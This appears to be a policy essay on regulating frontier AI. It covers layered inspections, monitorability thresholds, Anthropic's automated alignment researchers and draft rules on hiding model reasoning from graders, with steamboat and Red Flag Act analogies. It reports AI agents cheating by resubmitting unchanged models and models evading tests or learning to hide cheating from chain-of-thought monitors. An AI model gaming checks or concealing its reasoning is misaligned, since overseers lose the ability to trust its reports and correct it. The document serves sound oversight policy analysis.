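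Using several kinds of inspection helps if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss half of the dangerous models would together miss one in eight if their mistakes were unrelated. But a more capable model may be better both at recognising tests and at controlling what it writes, so it could evade two checks at once. Separately written computer programs have also been found to share mistakes.

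A weak inspection can do harm if people read too much into a pass, as buyers did with the fire tests on Grenfell's insulation. A developer might also keep adjusting a model until it passes, which could train it only to pass the test. Inspectors can guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the developer and by examining the model in real use, which is how researchers caught Volkswagen. OpenAI already monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools.

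Inspection works better while people can still follow what a model is doing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and proposes monitorability as the subject of the first shared safety threshold. An inspector could use planted examples to check whether a company meets such a threshold, without first settling whether its model is aligned.

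## Should the law name a technique, a result or a process?

OpenAI's proposed threshold for monitorability would be a performance rule. A prescriptive rule, which would require developers to use a particular training method, makes sense only if somebody has a method that works.

### Is there a technique to require?

In August, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten common failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and then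 tried again.

Each test was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new training closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would average 63%, but its geometric mean would be only 43%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. A legal test of alignment would need a similar formula, or a developer could offset a dangerous weakness with strengths elsewhere.

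According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most of the simulated conversations the researchers ran with Petri, an auditing tool. Computing time would hardly be an obstacle to requiring such methods, since each needed half an hour on a single chip.

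It is much harder to say what a law would require, because the agents found a different method for each failure. Against sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. A method that reduces one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite research on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way however someone frames a question. This training reduces sycophancy but can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

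The researchers also ran a test closer to commercial practice, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with some 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early model's score on the same kind of Petri audit that the researchers used for the comparison. The result shows that it could raise that score with little time and data, but not how the retrained model would behave elsewhere.

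Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test. Others may appear only during work that lasts for days. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and OpenAI traced much of the July misbehaviour to that kind of training.

Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Developers could do the same with a legal test. If a bad model has a 2% chance of passing on each try through random variation, and its developer can try 150 times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. A rule that sets a pass mark therefore has to limit retries or make developers report all of them.

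Anthropic also rates the risk from its own models as low. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and noted that the company had rated the alignment risk of a more capable model, Fable 5, as "very low". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic rated the overall risk of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible", partly because it believed the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and could not deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence.

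These ratings are judgements about particular models and depend partly on the monitoring and security around those models. Anthropic does not claim to have a method that would make any model safe. The ratings also have no numbers, so a regulator could not tell how much the risk rose between two models that Anthropic rates "very low".

### Leveson's warning about boilers and software

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, argued that steam engines and computers both spread faster than the understanding needed to make them safe. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

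James Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he thought the boilers would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built the engines he had refused to build. They quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder but knew much less about what happened in the boiler. They fitted safety valves and fusible plugs, yet explosions kept increasing, partly because the designers had misunderstood the causes. The designers had also assumed that owners and crews would behave sensibly, although many had little training and could earn more by overriding the devices.

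Leveson saw the same pattern in software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the hardware interlocks that were standard on such equipment because they trusted the program instead. Between 1985 and 1987 several patients received massive overdoses, and the company eventually put hardware protection back. More generally, she thought software engineers were inventing methods much faster than they were testing them, and that some authorities were already requiring methods nobody had validated.

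She therefore warned against standards that require a specific method. Such a standard falls behind the technology, and manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than it requires. People who profit from a method may also dominate the drafting. She preferred general criteria for acceptable methods and a duty on competent engineers to choose the best one available.

She also complained that engineers name techniques after the property they hope to achieve. The name "alignment training," for example, describes the developer's goal, so a developer could comply with a law that required alignment training by name even if the training achieved very little.

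The steamboat laws support only part of her argument. In 1852, when engineers still understood boilers poorly, Congress required both the Evans guard and a hydrostatic test. The guard was a failure, but the test, which depended much less on theory, lasted. Congress could safely name a way of testing boilers before it could safely name a device to protect them. The same may be true of AI, if inspectors can find a test that models don't recognise as one.

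### What the law already requires

None of the three main laws on frontier models names a training technique that developers must use.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also document how it trained the model, including any alignment work. Regulators can therefore find out which techniques a developer used, but the Act does not require any of them.

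The Act's voluntary Code of Practice is more detailed. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. The Code suggests measures such as filtering the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and making its reasoning more transparent, and developers can choose among them as long as the result is appropriate to the risk.

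California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework, explain how they use recognised standards, and assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about that risk. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

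New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a performance rule, though a vague one. The governor and legislators later dropped it and brought the law closer to California's, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

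That leaves mostly process requirements, and an older American law shows their weakness. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, by the law student Keith Lindsey, describes how the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made manufacturers tell the truth about what was in a medicine. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not stop them from making false claims about what the medicine cured. A seller could keep selling a useless cancer remedy as long as the label was accurate about its ingredients. Until 1938, Congress did not require manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Similarly, a developer can meet the core requirements of SB 53 by publishing an honest framework and following it, even if the framework would not work.

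### One practice, three rules

OpenAI's proposal to hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders is specific enough to show how the choice would work. A grader, usually another AI model, scores the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a coding model writes in its notes that it will fake a test result, then fakes it. If the grader reads the notes and lowers the score, training could teach the model either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing it down. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model under this kind of pressure could learn to keep cheating and stop mentioning it. If the grader never sees the notes, training puts less pressure on the model to censor them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the notes may then reveal an intention to misbehave that training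 has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Keeping the notes from the grader would not make the model aligned, but it could help people notice misbehavior, much as the glass water gauge warned a steamboat's engineer of danger without making the boiler stronger.

A legislator could turn the practice into any of the three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | During reinforcement learning, a developer shall not let a model's written reasoning affect its reward or the choice of examples it learns from. |
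| Performance | A developer shall not use or release a frontier model unless a monitor that reads its reasoning catches at least 95% of an inspector's planted cases of misbehaviour and wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless ones. |
| Process | A developer shall log what every grader receives, have somebody outside the training team check the logs during each run, and report any exposed reasoning to the regulator within 15 days. |

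The prescriptive rule covers the choice of examples because a developer could otherwise hide the notes from every grader, then delete each run in which the notes revealed cheating. That would teach the model much the same lesson as grading the notes would. The performance rule limits false alarms because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted case.

#### Evidence

The argument for the prescriptive rule is persuasive, but researchers don't yet know how much exposure of a model's written reasoning to graders does real damage. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw this reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, and it found no sign that this had made them harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed in an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A small amount of accidental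 exposure may therefore be harmless, but these cases can't show what would happen if a developer graded the reasoning deliberately and heavily.

The prescriptive rule also would not guarantee readable reasoning. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, yet GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The performance rule would catch such a decline whatever the cause. The process rule needs the least scientific support, because knowing what the graders saw would be useful under almost any theory.

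#### Cost

Hiding the reasoning from graders takes little work, because they have less text to read. But the developer loses a way to improve the model, since it can no longer reward clear or careful reasoning directly.

The performance rule could cost much more. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". If the small model cost a quarter as much per word but wrote six times as many words, it would cost 50% more to run for the same quality of work.

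#### Checkability

An inspector with access to the training system could test the prescriptive rule without needing an opinion about alignment. He could insert a nonsense phrase into a model's reasoning and search for it in everything the graders receive. If the phrase appears there, the reasoning has leaked. But he would have to repeat the check for every kind of task and after every software change. OpenAI's engineers let reasoning reach the graders by accident, so an annual visit would probably miss many leaks.

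The performance rule is easier to test in some ways, because the inspector needs only the finished model and its full reasoning. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other companies can use them, and it has added results for older models, including o3, to their system cards. However, some of the tests rely on private data, and developers could train on the public ones. The results also depend on the monitor, because a better one will catch more from the same reasoning. The regulator would therefore have to use the same monitor for every company to get comparable figures.

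An inspector could easily read the logs that the process rule requires, but would be checking the company's own record of what happened. A company could also log every leak properly, report it within 15 days and do nothing about it.

#### Ageing

The prescriptive rule would become useless if developers stopped building models that reason in words. A model that did all its reasoning in its internal layers would have no written reasoning to expose, so its developer would comply without giving inspectors anything to read. That model would fail the performance rule. The looped design that OpenAI used in Astra suggests that developers could switch to such models while the law is still in force.

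Performance tests also become outdated. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to keep revising benchmarks because tasks become too easy for better models. A planted case of misbehaviour that is subtle today may be obvious in two years, and models may have learned to recognise it as a test, so somebody would have to keep updating the inspector's collection of cases. The process rule would probably last longest, because it requires so little.

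The three rules work better together than any does alone. The statute could require developers to keep their models monitorable and let a regulator set the numerical limits. A code could make keeping reasoning away from graders the expected practice, and let a company use another method if it can show that monitors still work. Inspectors could use the logs to investigate when a model failed. Aviation regulators already treat DO-178C as an expected practice that allows alternatives, but they can also refuse to certify an aircraft, a power no American regulator yet has over frontier models.

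### The danger of writing a rule too early

In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles on public roads to four miles an hour, and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The fears behind the law were reasonable, because the machines frightened horses and had already killed people, and some weighed 12 to 14 tons. But operators of horse-drawn carriages and railways, who stood to lose business, had also lobbied for strict limits.

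Lindsey recounts that members of Parliament proposed several distances for the person on foot, some as minimums and some as maximums. One member objected that slower engines would cause more obstruction, and thought ten miles an hour might be better than two in London. Nobody had evidence to settle the distance or the speed.

The law applied to any road vehicle not pulled by an animal, so it also covered the much lighter motor cars that German engineers introduced in the 1880s. Parliament had dropped the compulsory flag in 1878 but kept the person walking in front. In 1896 it removed that requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

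Critics have long blamed these laws for Britain's slow start in the car industry. Lindsey reports the charge but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond his scope. The charge is probably exaggerated, because petrol cars had existed for only about ten years when Parliament relaxed the rules. In the two decades before petrol cars appeared, the laws held back steam vehicles, which might not have become popular anyway.

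Strict rules can also provide some safety. Leveson describes British rules on electrical insulation that were stricter than necessary and which some people blamed for the slow spread of electric power. British engineers in the 1890s replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that accidents were so common in the United States as to be "part and parcel of the system".

Lindsey's modern example of premature precision is SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts projected that the cost of that many calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The regulator could have changed the number of calculations but not the $100 million, so the bill would have covered fewer models each year as training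 became cheaper. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used about 3% of the threshold number of calculations, yet on one test it outscored frontier models from a few months earlier. An early draft had also covered models that performed as well as those above the threshold, but its sponsors removed that clause under industry pressure.

SB 53 avoids one of these problems by also using a company's revenue, which doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper. It still relies on the number of calculations used to train a model, but it requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

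### The danger of leaving it vague

Lindsey also criticises California's SB 1047 for leaving important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. He thinks this could have created gaps like those in the steamboat law of 1838, which never defined a sound boiler.

The comparison between the 1838 law and SB 1047 is less convincing. In 1838 Congress gave nobody the job of filling in the details, so each inspector applied his own idea of safety, and the law offered no way to correct him. SB 1047 at least named the people who would write the rules, as Massachusetts did when it set up its boiler board. Leaving technical matters to a competent body with a deadline is different from leaving them to each inspector.

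Lindsey wants AI rules to be specific, but also flexible enough to change with the technology. Legislators can do both by separating the requirements they expect to last from those they don't. A duty to keep models monitorable could stay in the statute for decades, while the instruction about graders belongs in a code that a board can revise in months.

Lawmakers could also give any named technique an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for it again. If the Red Flag Act had expired every ten years, Parliament would have had to defend the requirement that a person walk ahead of each road locomotive in 1875, when critics were already ridiculing the requirement, and again in 1885, just as the first petrol cars were appearing in Germany.
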